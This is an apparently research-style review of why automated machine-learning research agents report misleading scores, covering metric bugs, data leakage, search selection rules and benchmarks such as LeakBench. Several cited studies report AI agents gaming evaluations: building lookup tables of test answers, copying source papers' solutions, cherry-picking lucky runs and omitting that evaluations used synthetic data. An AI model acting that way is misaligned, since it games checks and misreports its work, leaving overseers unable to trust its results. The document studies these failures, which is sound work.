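The AIRS-Bench cases can be read the same way. An agent probably wouldn't build a lookup table of test answers by accident. The Winograd case is more ambiguous, because the agent downloaded a file labelled as validation data and may not have known that AIRS-Bench used it as the test set. Neither score is useful evidence of the agent's ability. Whether the agent acted deliberately matters mainly for prevention, because a clear instruction may stop a deliberate strategy, but only a check of the code or the data will catch an accident.

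### How common the faults are

The broadest evidence on agents comes from a 2026 study of their solutions to 220 data science tasks. According to two AI-generated summaries of the study in SnipVote's *Agentic data science solutions often contain methodological failures* (2026), most solutions contained at least one methodological failure, such as data leakage or improper validation. Both summaries also state that stronger models and more elaborate agent software did not remove the problem. One adds that leakage was associated with higher reported accuracy.

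This link fits Roth's controlled experiments, in which most planted leaks raised the score. If the link holds generally, anyone who picks the most accurate of several agent solutions is more likely to pick a leaking one. The summaries don't give the strength of the link or the exact failure rate, so "most" could mean anything from just over half to nearly all. They also group leakage with other methodological errors, so the result is not a rate for leakage alone.

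Other work suggests that the rate depends heavily on the system and the definition. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) tested two automated research systems in several leakage scenarios and observed none of its predefined forms of leakage in one system, The AI Scientist v2. It did find other practices that weakened the results, and some of the generated papers did not disclose that the evaluation used synthetic data or only part of the data. The study attributes this behaviour to internal feedback that appears to favour quick routes to high performance.

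*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) audited records of agent runs on 15 benchmarks for shortcuts and found rates from 0% to 67%. On Frontier Science, 331 of 494 runs had a confirmed problem, usually because the agent had found the source paper and copied its solution. On AutoLab, 24 of 36 runs did. No other benchmark exceeded 21.7%, and five had no cases. Five of the 15 samples contained only runs that already looked suspicious, so their percentages don't represent the whole benchmark. Even so, the spread suggests that a benchmark's design strongly influences how often agents take shortcuts, particularly whether it lets them reach the answers.

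Final results alone would not reveal these rates. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 800 runs by eight combinations of model and agent software on 100 research tasks, and sorted the failures into 45 patterns. One pattern is being right for the wrong reason, which means reaching a correct conclusion through flawed work. A candidate with a faulty validation procedure can fit this pattern if its model happens to be good. It would pass any check of test performance alone, and later candidates could then inherit its faulty scoring code. Fei and colleagues found that many failures left no trace in the final report, so their automated judge also examined the code, logs and data files.

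No one appears to have published a rate for silent metric bugs. Hambardzumyan and colleagues write that faults in running and scoring candidates frequently corrupt the search signal, but they give no count and only one worked example, the chatbot script. To measure the rate, researchers would need to save each candidate's validation predictions and labels, recompute the score with trusted code, and compare it with the score the candidate printed.

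## Why does search select a candidate with a false score and keep it?

Even one silent metric bug can make a search go wrong. If an agent's scoring code is correct for 99 of 100 candidates, the search still compares all 100 scores and builds on the best one, which may well be the false one.

### The chance of at least one bug

A simple model shows how the risk grows with the length of a run. It is only illustrative, because its bug rates are assumptions and not measurements. Suppose each new candidate has a probability $p$ of containing a bug that gives it a better score than any sound candidate can reach, and suppose candidates are independent of each other. The probability that at least one such candidate appears among $N$ is

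$$P = 1-(1-p)^N$$

| Assumed bug rate | 20 candidates | 100 candidates | 500 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 10% | 39% |
| 1% | 18% | 63% | 99.3% |
| 5% | 64% | 99.4% | Almost 100% |

The first bug also tends to appear early in a long run. If each candidate has a 1% chance of a bug, an average of 37% of a 100-candidate run remains when the first bugged candidate appears, counting runs without one as zero. For a 500-candidate run, the average is 80%.

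Agents that test more candidates per day are therefore more likely to encounter a bug on any given day. Hambardzumyan and colleagues estimate that an agent running one experiment at a time tests only 1 to 20 candidates a day on compute-heavy tasks, and that eight GPUs multiply this by about eight. If 1% of candidates have a bug, going from 20 candidates a day to 160 raises the chance of at least one bug that day from 18% to 80%.

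Bugs in real candidates are not independent. A language model may make a certain mistake often on one task and never on another. If the bug rate were 10% on a tenth of all tasks and zero on the rest, the average would still be 1%, but only about 10% of 100-candidate runs would contain a bug, compared with 63% if bugs were independent. Within an affected run, however, code is copied between candidates, so one bug can spread to dozens of them.

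### The optimizer's curse

Ordinary noise also misleads a search that picks the best score, but its effect grows much more slowly. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this problem. Even if the estimate of each option's value is right on average, the option with the highest estimate tends to be worse than estimated, because a high estimate is more likely to be too high than too low.

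For three options of equal true value, the average disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations of the estimation error. It shrinks when the true values differ, because the option with the highest estimate is then often the best one. With true values spaced one standard deviation apart, the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time and the average disappointment is 0.54. With a spacing of two, the figures are 92% and 0.21.

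The original paper gave 0.22 and 0.05 for those two disappointments. Smith and Winkler (2007) published a correction after a reader, Tim Nieman, alerted them to a mistake in their simulation. Their program had run and printed believable numbers that understated the curse.

The best score's expected lead from luck alone grows slowly with the number of candidates $N$, roughly as $\sqrt{2\ln N}$. If all the candidates are equally good and their errors follow a normal distribution, the best of 100 scores lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the truth, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. In the earlier example of models with a true accuracy of 0.80 and a standard error of 0.013, the best of 100 scores would be about 0.83, and the best of 1,000 about 0.84.

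A metric bug has no such limit. It can raise a candidate's score from 0.80 to 1.00 in one step, regardless of the number of validation examples.

Smith and Winkler's remedy for noise also fails here. They recommend a Bayesian adjustment, which pulls each estimate towards the value expected beforehand, more strongly when the estimate is noisier. This corrects the expected disappointment. But if every candidate has the same prior expectation and the same noise, the adjustment leaves their order unchanged, so a log-loss of 0.0 still ranks first. To demote that candidate, the adjustment would have to account explicitly for broken scoring code.

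### Greedy search and inherited scoring code

AIDE's greedy rule selects the candidate with the highest fitness:

$$v^\star=\arg\max_{v\in V_t}\mathcal{F}(v)$$

Once a candidate on the chatbot task reports a log-loss of 0.0, the search follows this rule and picks it every time it tries to improve a candidate. AIDE stops writing new drafts once it has its initial set, so no later draft competes with the bugged candidate.

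The children will often have the same bug as their parent. In the version by Toledo and colleagues, the Improve prompt contains the parent's complete code and printed output, along with instructions to make one improvement and "keep the EVALUATION CONSISTENT". Keeping the evaluation consistent makes the two scores comparable, which is sensible when the parent's scoring is sound, but it also preserves any fault in that scoring.

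In the agents that use Toledo and colleagues' own operators, the size of the requested change depends on how many children the parent already has. The prompt specifies a minimal, low-risk tweak for the first two children and a substantial extension from the sixth child on. The earliest children of a bugged candidate are therefore the least likely to receive new scoring code.

The language model could still repair the bug. It receives the printed 0.0, and a capable model may recognise that such a score is impossible. But if the repaired child reports a correct score of 1.02, the search treats the repair as a sharp drop in quality, from a perfect score to a mediocre one. The greedy rule then returns to the parent and tries again.

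A greedy search therefore cannot recover even if the language model often repairs the bug. Let $r$ be the probability that a child repairs it. After 50 children, the tree contains about $50r$ repaired candidates, but the search has selected none of them. A better language model raises $r$, but the search still selects the candidate with the false score unless something outside the selection rule removes that score.

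The kind of bug determines how the search uses its remaining time. The text-label bug returns 0.0 for every model, so all the children that inherit it are tied. If the program breaks ties by choosing the earliest candidate, as Python's `max` does, it revises the same script until time runs out. If it chooses the latest, it moves from child to child without evidence that one is better than another.

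With other bugs, the false score still improves when the model does. When the house-price script reports its error in logarithms, a better model still gets a lower number, perhaps 0.09 instead of 0.1. A greedy search that adopts this script can therefore keep making real improvements to it. The harm is then the difference in performance between this branch and the better branches it displaced, which may be small.

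### Rank-based selection

Evolutionary agents don't always pick the leader, which gives honest candidates some chance. AIRA2 sorts its $N$ candidates by fitness, gives the best a rank of 1, and selects candidate $i$ as a parent with probability

$$p(i)=\frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j},\qquad w_i=(N+1-r_i)^{1/T}$$

Here $w_i$ is the candidate's weight, $r_i$ is its rank and $T$ is a temperature that sets how strongly the rule favours the leaders. Hambardzumyan and colleagues use $T=0.2$, so the exponent is 5. In a population of ten, the leader has a weight of $10^5$, the runner-up $9^5$, and so on, for a total of 220,825.

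| Rank | Chance of selection as parent |
|---|---|
| 1 | 45.3% |
| 2 | 26.7% |
| 3 | 14.8% |
| 4 | 7.6% |
| 5 | 3.5% |
| 6 to 10 together | 2.0% |

If only the top-ranked candidate has the bug, the search selects it as the parent 45% of the time. If two of its children inherit the bug and rank second and third, the search selects one of the three 87% of the time. AIRA2 also uses crossover, which combines two parents, in 15% of cases. If it draws the two parents independently while those three candidates lead, at least one parent has the bug 98% of the time, and the child may take its scoring code from either.

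Hambardzumyan and colleagues chose selection by rank because the size and scale of scores vary widely between tasks. Ranks also limit how much a false score can raise a candidate's chance of selection. A candidate with a false log-loss of 0.0 ranks first, just as it would with 0.97 if the next best were 0.98. In a population of 100, the first-ranked candidate has only a 5.8% chance of selection.

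However, this protection weakens as the bugged family grows. In a large population at $T=0.2$, a family that holds the top fraction $f$ of places supplies about $1-(1-f)^6$ of the parents. If each child repairs the bug with probability $r$, and the population keeps every candidate, the family's share settles where

$$f=(1-r)\left[1-(1-f)^6\right]$$

While $f$ is small, the family's share of parents is about $6f$, so the family tends to grow unless more than five in six children repair the bug. If half the children repair it ($r=0.5$), the family settles at 49% of the population but supplies 98% of the parents. About half of all new candidates then have sound scoring, but the search almost never uses them as parents. This calculation leaves out crossover and assumes that every bugged candidate outranks every sound one.

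The published version of AIRA2 scores candidates outside their own code, so the text-label bug could not affect how it ranks them. The figures show what its selection rule would do with false scores.

Rank selection sometimes returns to a candidate whose score has fallen. On a task about magnetic interactions in molecules, AIRA2 added a second prediction target and the score got worse. The next agent built on that candidate anyway. Training had used only 15 minutes of a possible nine hours, so the agent trained a larger model for longer. The result earned a bronze medal, and later revisions reached gold.

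A candidate with repaired scoring code could get a second chance in the same way, but it could not regain the lead. The molecular model did so because its real quality rose above the earlier best. On the chatbot task, a correctly scored candidate can improve as much as the data allow and still rank below the false score of 0.0.

### Fitness-proportional selection

The evolutionary agent by Toledo and colleagues uses the scores themselves instead of ranks. It selects each parent with a probability equal to that candidate's share of the population's total fitness:

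$$\pi_{\text{sel}}(v)=\frac{\mathcal{F}(v)}{\sum_{u\in V_t}\mathcal{F}(u)}$$

The agent first rescales the scores to run from 0 for the worst value seen during the search to 1 for the best. For a loss $\ell$, where lower is better, this gives

$$\mathcal{F}=\frac{\ell_{\text{worst}}-\ell}{\ell_{\text{worst}}-\ell_{\text{best}}}$$

Take a small population with honest losses of 0.98, 1.05 and 1.10, and then add one candidate with a false loss of 0.0:

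| Reported loss | Fitness before | Chance as parent before | Fitness after | Chance as parent after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 (false) | – | – | 1.00 | 87% |
| 0.98 | 1.00 | 71% | 0.11 | 9% |
| 1.05 | 0.42 | 29% | 0.05 | 4% |
| 1.10 | 0.00 | 0% | 0.00 | 0% |

On the chatbot task, a score of 0.98 would win a gold medal, and guessing equal probabilities scores about 1.10. The false score of 0.0 squeezes the range between them into the bottom ninth of the fitness scale. Unlike a rank, fitness here depends on how extreme the false score is. If the bug had produced 0.90 instead, the real score of 0.98 would have had a fitness of 0.60.

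New candidates then replace the least fit members of the population. Toledo and colleagues generate five candidates per generation, so in this example about four of the first five would have the false leader as a parent. If most of them inherit its scoring code, every member of the population could have the bug within a generation or two. Each would then have a fitness of 1, so parent selection would be random.

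A falsely bad score also does harm, because the agent scales fitness between the best and worst scores of the whole search. One of the column-order mistakes described earlier gives a good model a log-loss of 2.303. If that is the worst score seen, the candidates with correct scores of 0.98 and 1.05 get fitness values of 1.00 and 0.95, so the agent barely prefers the gold-medal candidate. The distortion remains even after the faulty candidate has left the population.

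### Tree search and the exploration constant

Monte Carlo tree search has an explicit mechanism for returning to neglected branches. Starting from the root, Toledo and colleagues' tree-search agent repeatedly moves to the child with the highest UCT score (upper confidence bound for trees):

$$h_{\text{UCT}}(v\mid u)=Q(v)+c\sqrt{\frac{\log N(u)}{N(v)+\varepsilon}}$$

$Q(v)$ is the average fitness of the candidates evaluated in that branch, $N(v)$ is the number of those evaluations, and $N(u)$ is the same count for the parent. The tiny constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. The second term is a bonus that grows while the search does not visit a branch and shrinks when it does. The exploration constant $c$ sets the size of the bonus.

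This agent uses the same rescaling as the evolutionary agent. Suppose a root has two branches, one with a false loss of 0.0 and one with a correct loss of 0.98. Their average fitness values are 1.00 and 0.11, respectively. The correct branch has been visited once, and every child in the bugged branch inherits the bug. The search returns to the correct branch only when that branch's bonus exceeds the bugged branch's bonus by more than 0.89.

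| Exploration constant | When the honest branch gets a second visit | Its visits in a search of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never | 1 |
| 0.25 | After more than 300,000 visits to the root | 1 |
| 0.75 | After about 15 visits to the root | About 4 |

Toledo and colleagues use 0.25 by default. At that value, a single false 0.0 ends work on the honest branch in any realistic run. Even at 0.75, the honest branch receives less than 1% of the visits.

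They tested all three values with AIDE's operators and found only marginal differences in medal rate. The experiment did not separate runs with false scores from the rest, so it can't show how much a larger $c$ helps once a false score appears. It does suggest that a designer tuning $c$ by average medal rate would have little reason to choose a larger value.

Averaging gives tree search one advantage over greedy search. A language model that notices the bug can change where the search goes, because each repaired child lowers its branch's average fitness. If half of the children in the bugged branch have repaired scoring and scores of about 0.98, the branch's average fitness falls to 0.55. With $c=0.25$, the correctly scored branch then gets its second visit after about 65 visits to the root instead of more than 300,000.

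The rescaling causes a further problem when the search returns to branches with valid scores. Two such branches, with losses of 0.98 and 1.05, differed by 0.58 in fitness before the false score but differ by only 0.06 after it. A modest exploration bonus easily outweighs that difference, so the search would divide its few visits to valid branches almost evenly between a gold-medal approach and a poor one. Fitness-proportional selection avoids this problem because the ratio between the two fitness values stays the same.

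### Does a perfect score halt exploration?

Hambardzumyan and colleagues write that a greedy or evolutionary search would take the 0.0 candidate as the global optimum, "halting further exploration". Whether the search actually halts depends on its stopping rule. The general scheme by Toledo and colleagues allows a search to stop when fitness reaches a threshold or progress stalls, and a perfect score would trigger either condition. But all of their agents stop at a time limit or a cap on candidates, and AIRA2 also runs until a time limit. Under those rules, the search continues to write, train and score new candidates, using as much compute as before.

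A false score changes where the search directs its effort. Greedy search applies all its improvement steps to the bugged candidate or its descendants. With three bugged leaders among ten candidates, AIRA2's rule would make 13% of its selections from the other seven, and in tree search that share would depend on $c$. "Halting" exploration is therefore close to accurate for greedy search, if exploration means work on other approaches, but too strong for the other two methods.

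Elsewhere in the paper, Hambardzumyan and colleagues describe such bugs as "destroying all future progress". This is more accurate, because AIDE and all of Toledo and colleagues' agents submit the candidate with the best validation score. A tree search could return to a branch with valid scores, develop it into a gold-medal model and still submit the script with the false 0.0. More exploration can't improve the submission while the false score stays in the ranking, even though it improves the candidates in the tree.

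The submission may still be good. If many bugged candidates tie at 0.0, the search submits one of them for reasons unrelated to quality, and its test score could be anything typical of that family. Later members of the family may even be better than the first, since the language model usually proposes sensible changes and does not rely on the score for all its ideas, but the search can no longer tell which changes helped.

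A false score that appears late in a run does less damage to the search, because good candidates with valid scores already exist by then. It still does just as much damage to the final choice, since a bugged candidate from the last minute can be selected over everything found in the previous 24 hours.

### Why rerunning removes noise but not a bug

Rerunning a candidate and averaging its scores is the usual treatment for noise. Write the reported score as $s=q+b+e$, where $q$ is the candidate's true quality, $b$ is a fixed error from a bug, and $e$ is random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The average of $k$ independent runs is

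$$\bar{s}=q+b+\bar{e},\qquad \text{SD}(\bar{e})=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{k}}$$

Ten runs reduce the noise by a factor of about 3.2 and leave $b$ unchanged.

Research on evolutionary algorithms suggests that search can often succeed despite noisy scores, even without reruns. Most theoretical work had assumed that an algorithm rescores its current candidate at each comparison, so that one lucky score cannot do lasting harm. In *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It*, Antipov and Doerr (2024) analysed algorithms that keep the original score instead.

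One study examined the (1+1) EA, a very simple algorithm that keeps one string of zeros and ones. At each step it flips one or more random bits and keeps the new string if it scores at least as well as the old one. The test problem, LeadingOnes, counts the ones before the first zero, so 11101011 scores 3. Noise sometimes flips a bit just before scoring. If it flips the fourth bit of that string, the scorer reads 11111011 and returns 5.

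Without a rerun, the algorithm stores the false 5, and strings that score 4 can no longer replace the current one. But flipping the fourth bit produces a string that truly scores 5. The algorithm flips one of the eight bits at random in each step, so this takes about eight steps on average if no further noise occurs. The stored score is then correct and the search continues.

Rescoring the current string introduces a different error. Suppose the algorithm has reached 11111110, which scores 7 out of 8, and noise flips the first bit during a rescore. The string now appears to score 0, so the algorithm will accept almost any replacement, including 01111110, which has a true score of 0. Near the optimum, most random changes make a string worse, so one bad rescore can undo a lot of progress.

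The difference in tolerance is large. Dirk Sudholt's *Analysing the Robustness of Evolutionary Algorithms to Noise* (2018) shows that, with rescoring, the expected running time grows exponentially once the noise probability rises much above $\log n/n^2$, where $n$ is the length of the string. For 512 bits, this is on the order of one faulty score in 40,000. For the version without rescoring, one-bit flips and a noise probability $q$, Antipov and Doerr prove an upper bound on the expected number of steps. Apart from a small term that does not depend on $n$, it is

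$$n^2\cdot\frac{1+q}{(1-q)^2}$$

With no noise this bound is $n^2$. With noise in a tenth of all scores it is about $1.36\,n^2$.

Their experiments agree with the theory. They ran each setting 128 times with strings of up to 512 bits. When noise flipped an average of one bit per score, the version without rescoring found the optimum within the time limit in every run except one, which needed about 1.4 times the limit. At 512 bits, the version with rescoring reached less than a tenth of the maximum score on average.

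These results cover one small algorithm on one artificial problem, although Antipov and Doerr expect them to extend to others. They explain that the search recovers from a false score because a candidate whose true score matches the false one is "not far away".

Other candidates can usually overtake a false score caused by a lucky data split. If luck makes a model with an accuracy of 0.80 appear to have 0.83, it blocks the search only until another candidate scores higher, which may take only a few good revisions. The text-label bug produces a log-loss of 0, which no correctly scored candidate can overtake because no reachable model predicts human preferences that well. Bugs with believable results fall between these extremes. For example, the partial label mismatch gives an untrained model a score of 0.984, which a correctly scored candidate can overtake only if it is good enough for a gold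 medal.

The theory also assumes that noise affects each new string's score independently, so a child of the misread string has its own small chance of error. In a search-based agent, the child copies the faulty scoring code, so the error passes down the branch and each new candidate's score seems to confirm the false one.

Search procedures were exploiting deterministic scoring faults long before language models wrote the candidates. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2018) describes how Robert Feldt used evolutionary search in 1997 to design a controller for the cable that slows aircraft as they land on a carrier. The fitness function rewarded low stress on the aircraft, the cable and the pilot. Feldt expected the search to need many generations, but almost at once it produced controllers with nearly perfect scores, even for heavy bombers.

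Feldt found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the physics simulator. Some controllers applied a force so large that the number overflowed: it was too big for the computer to store and rolled over to zero. The simulator then recorded no stress and returned a perfect score for a landing that would have destroyed the aircraft. Running the same simulation again would have given the same zero. Feldt discovered the fault because the scores became too good too quickly for a problem he knew was hard.

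## How much performance do real agents lose to unreliable scores?

In 2025, Toledo and colleagues measured how much performance agents lose to unreliable scores by guiding them with their candidates' test scores, which agents never have in practice. The agents' medal rates rose by 9 to 17 percentage points, depending on the search method. The experiment did not separate the different causes of misleading scores, so this gain reflects all of them together. Work from 2026 narrows down the causes, and one benchmark, LeakBench, isolates a single fault.

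### Reported medals and real medals

The experiment used MLE-bench Lite, which contains 22 of MLE-bench's 75 competitions. Results vary so much from run to run that the researchers chose many runs on fewer tasks. They ran each agent 20 times per task with DeepSeek R1, an open-weight reasoning model, and 10 times with OpenAI's o3. Each run had 24 hours and one GPU. The four agents were AIDE and three that used the researchers' own operators, called AIRA, each with a different search method (greedy, tree or evolutionary).

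If a run stopped at any moment, the agent would submit the candidate with the best validation score so far. The researchers checked whether that candidate would win a medal if its validation score were its test score, and whether its real test score would win one. For AIDE, the medal rate based on validation scores keeps rising for the whole 24 hours, while the rate based on test scores levels off and slips a little. The AIRA agents show a smaller gap.

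The drop in the test medal rate is more worrying than the plateau. An agent replaces its leading candidate only when another has a better reported validation score. If the drop is real, the later leaders are on average worse than the ones they replaced.

### Choosing by test score

Toledo and colleagues then compared three conditions with DeepSeek R1. In the standard one, validation scores guide both the search and the final choice. In the second, validation scores guide the search, but the researchers pick the final candidate by its test score. In the third, test scores guide both. The last two are forms of oracle selection, which no real agent could use.

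| Agent | Gain when test scores guide search and final choice | Share of that gain from the final choice alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIRA, tree search | 9.4 points | All |
| AIRA, evolutionary search | 12.4 points | All |
| AIRA, greedy search | 15 points | More than 60% |
| AIDE, greedy search | 16.6 points | More than 60% |

Changing only which candidate the agents submitted raised medal rates by 9 to 13 points. This was the whole gain for tree and evolutionary search, so those agents had already written better candidates but had not chosen them. The greedy agents also gained from better guidance during the search, by up to 6 points for AIRA's greedy agent and up to 7 for AIDE. This fits the tendency of greedy search to keep revising a candidate with a falsely high score instead of writing better ones that it could submit at the end.

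These losses are large compared with the gains from better agent design. Replacing AIDE's operators with AIRA's raised the medal rate of greedy search from 39.8% to 45.5%. AIDE would reach about 56% if it could use test scores, compared with 47.7% for the best agent without them.

Shortlisting the three candidates with the best validation scores recovers most of the loss. When the researchers counted the best test score among those three, medal rates rose by about 10 percentage points. The best candidate is therefore often near the top of the validation ranking but not first.

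For most runs, this result is evidence against the worst case, in which a family of bugged candidates fills the top places and a shortlist of three contains nothing else. The result could be explained by one bugged leader with sound candidates just behind it, or by ordinary noise among candidates of similar quality.

### What the oracle gains include

A metric bug, a leak, a lucky split and adaptive overfitting all produce the same evidence here, a validation score better than the test score. Toledo and colleagues attribute the gap to finite samples and overfitting. Hambardzumyan and colleagues add implementation bugs and faulty score extraction. Based on their later experiment, covered in the next section, they blame inconsistent scoring more than overfitting.

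Results for single competitions don't show how much performance agents lose to unreliable scores either. AIRA's greedy agent with o3 won no medals in 20 runs on the chatbot contest. False scores of 0.0 could have caused that, but the same agent also won no medals in many other hard competitions.

Luck in the test scores also inflates the results of oracle selection. In the earlier example, every model had a true accuracy of 0.80, but luck raised the best of 100 scores to about 0.83. If those were test scores and bronze required 0.82, the oracle would win a medal with a model no better than the other 99. Real candidates are scored on the same test examples, so their errors are correlated, which reduces the effect but does not eliminate it.

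The shortlist has a similar advantage, because it gets three attempts. If each attempt had an independent 47% chance of a medal, at least one of the three would earn one 85% of the time. The real gain was only about 10 points, so the top candidates in a run mostly succeed or fail together. Some of the 10 points must still come from the extra attempts. Any real rule for making the final choice from the same candidates would therefore gain less than the 9 to 13 points.

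### Runs of up to 90 hours

More time helped the AIRA agents at first. Toledo and colleagues repeated the experiment with 10 runs per task and extended it to 90 hours, although they give the length as up to five days in their main text. AIDE stopped improving, while AIRA's greedy and tree-search agents kept winning more medals after the first 24 hours.

Tree search stopped improving and began to decline at around hour 50. Greedy search peaked at a medal rate of about 53%, which was 6 points above the best result at 24 hours, and then declined too. The validation scores of both agents kept climbing, and by the end the gap between their reported and real medals was similar to AIDE's. Longer search had found better candidates, but also more candidates whose validation scores were too high.

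### Newer agents and models

Stronger language models have not removed the loss. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* ran five agents on 30 MLE-bench competitions for 24 hours, with the same hardware and language model. The table gives medal rates with GLM 5.2, a 2026 open-weight model. These rates are not comparable with the headline results of MLEvolve and ScienceFlow, which used different tasks and models.

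| Agent | Final choice by the agent's own scores | Final choice by test score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceFlow | 24.4% | 40.0% | 15.6 |
| MLEvolve | 39.2% | 50.0% | 10.8 |
| AiScientist | 47.1% | 49.9% | 2.8 |
| Malena | 62.5% | 65.0% | 2.5 |
| Arbor | 45.8% | 47.5% | 1.7 |

MLEvolve, a tree-search agent that ranks candidates by self-reported scores, loses about as much as the 2025 agents did. With a different model, Kimi K3, it loses 13.3 points. Malena is a plain coding agent that works in one continuous session. With Kimi K3, it leads MLEvolve by 10 points when each agent selects from its own candidates, but by only 2.3 points under oracle selection. Much of the gap between the two agents therefore comes from how well they select.

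In an experiment on 29 competitions that varied how a coding agent's attempts shared information, fully independent attempts lost 6.8 percentile points to imperfect selection, greedy search lost 2.8, and Malena lost 1.9. Malena may have lost the least because it reuses a single validation procedure throughout its session, which makes its scores comparable. Each independent attempt designs its own data split, so ranking them means comparing scores from different tests.

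To probe whether scores are hard to compare because they come from different validation procedures, the researchers had one early attempt set up a shared procedure for all later ones. In 12-hour runs, the gap between the submitted candidate and the best available one fell from 5.4 points to 2.0. However, the best available candidate also fell from the 68th percentile to the 63rd, and the submitted candidates were slightly worse than before. A smaller gap is therefore not always an improvement. The researchers present comparability as a hypothesis, since they did not test whether the gap grows with the number of different validation procedures.

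Adding agents can make selection much harder. On 14 competitions, three parallel Malena sessions that exchanged messages won medals in 33.3% of runs when they selected their own solutions and 53.0% with oracle selection. A single session won medals in 55.7% of runs with its own selection and 60.4% with oracle selection.

*Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (2026) compared pairs of solutions and found that the one with the better local validation score also had the better test score 72.2% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The paper attributes the errors to validation overfitting and to differences between the training and test data. Those differences would make validation scores misleading even if the script were written perfectly.

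### How much of the loss is overfitting?

There is good evidence that repeated use of a validation set does little harm by itself. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had Claude-based agents improve models on eight datasets, for up to several hundred iterations each. The agents could request validation scores but not see the validation examples. On all eight datasets, performance on a separate holdout set closely followed the validation score throughout the search.

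In a second experiment, agents that learned only whether each new model beat the previous best did as well on the holdout data as agents that saw exact scores, or slightly better. This suggests that most useful changes have effects large enough to stand out from noise.

Bertran and colleagues also deliberately produced severe overfitting. They gave the agents full access to the validation examples, told them to maximise the score "at all costs", and made some tasks easier to exploit with smaller validation sets or mislabelled examples. In this setup, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result at 38 of 102 points where an agent set a new best score. In many of these cases, the agents had trained on the validation examples.

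The first result suggests that adaptive overfitting explains only part of the loss in the 2025 experiments, and that inconsistent splits, noise and faulty scoring explain more of it. The comparison is indirect, because the tasks and language models differ. The classification tasks also had validation sets of at least 5,000 examples, while some Kaggle competitions provide far fewer, so chance can affect their scores more.

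### More candidates, worse choices

In one experiment, selecting programs by score did harm even without any search. *The Little Scientist* (2026) studied agents that write programs to find motifs, short DNA patterns that regulatory proteins bind to. A small proxy test with 15 synthetic proteins scored each program, and a larger benchmark with 53 real proteins measured its quality. The researchers repeatedly drew $N$ programs at random from a pool of 114 and kept the one with the best proxy score.

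As the number of programs drawn, $N$, grew, the kept program did worse on the full benchmark. One program in the pool caused this decline because it had the top proxy score but abnormally poor real performance, and larger draws were more likely to include it. Without repeats, a draw of 10 has a 9% chance of including it, and a draw of 57 has a 50% chance. In a second pool of 83 programs with no such outlier, larger draws improved the result until it levelled off.

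Smaller errors also accumulate when agents report their best results. *ScientistOne* (2026) checked the headline numbers of five automated research systems against reruns of their code and confirmed 22 errors. In 13 of these, the rerun gave a different value for the same metric. Nine of the differences were within 5% of the reported number and could have come from a change of random seed, but all nine favoured the system. Random noise would have raised some scores and lowered others, so the pattern suggests selection of lucky results.

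*Beyond fabrication* (2026) describes a similar case from an evaluation called InnovationEval. Agents made many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. Once the evaluators removed this selection, little of the claimed improvement remained.

Misleading scores can also change which agent looks best. In *VibeTraining-Bench* (2026), where agents repeatedly improve another AI system, GPT-6 Astra led on validation for the programming benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.1 but scored 13.5% on the test set, against 22.4% for Kimi K3. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) compared agents that built software to process recordings of Quran recitation. One group's lead in raw score looked decisive, but it disappeared when the researchers added a paragraph telling the agents about a held-out test set. The added paragraph also stopped the agents from memorising answers.

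### LeakBench

All these measurements mix several causes. *LeakBench*, published in October 2026, instead plants one known fault and leaves the rest of the evaluation intact. An agent builds a model that predicts at admission whether a patient will die in hospital. The main dataset is synthetic, with a death rate of about 8%. Three of its seven variables (length of stay, procedures, and later complications) leak because they are not yet known at admission.

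The benchmark marks each variable $j$ as available or unavailable:

$$A_j=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } t_j\le t_{\text{pred}}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $t_j$ is the time when the value becomes known and $t_{\text{pred}}$ is the time of the prediction. If the agent's model uses any variables with $A_j=0$, the benchmark retrains the same model without them. The difference between the two scores is the effect of the leak.

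The main score is AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of the model's alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of deaths it predicts. AUPRC summarises precision across all levels of recall. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scores about 0.08 on this dataset.

The simplest agent uses plain forward selection and no language model. In all 10 repetitions, each with newly generated data, it selected all three leaking variables. Its apparent AUPRC was 0.466, compared with 0.291 without the leaks, so the leaks accounted for more than a third of the score. Searching by AUPRC instead of AUC did not change which variables it chose.

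A separate comparison shows how this misleads a choice between models:

| Model | Apparent AUPRC | AUPRC without leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Simple agent that uses the leaking variables | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Logistic regression without leaks | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Hand-built expert model without leaks | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A search that ranks these models by apparent score picks the first, although the second is better. The leak inflates the first model's score by 0.18, but choosing that model loses only 0.06, the difference between the second model's 0.33 and the first's 0.27, so a large inflation can accompany a modest loss in performance. The first model reaches 0.27 only if someone notices the leak and retrains it. A hospital that used the original model at admission would have no values for three of its inputs.

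*LeakBench* also tested language-model agents that explore the data with Python and then choose the variables. One set of instructions asked for the highest AUC without specifying when the prediction takes place. The other told the agent to predict at admission and use no later information. The table shows how many runs included at least one leaking variable.

| Agent and month (2026) | Prediction time not given | Told to predict at admission |
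|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3, August | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| GPT-4o, August | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, September | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

In the first condition, an agent that does not know the prediction time breaks no instruction when it uses length of stay, so those runs measure the effect of an incomplete task description more than a lack of skill. Still, in the benchmark study, Claude Fable 5.1 confirmed that the leaking variables raised the score and then left them out, which shows that an agent can infer the rule from the task. Three runs through a chat interface are too few to estimate how reliably it does so.

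The newer models followed the explicit rule every time, but zero leaks in 10 runs is compatible with a true leak rate as high as 31% (the upper end of the 95% confidence interval). The August runs lack full records, and the software changed between the two months, so the improvement may not come from the models alone.

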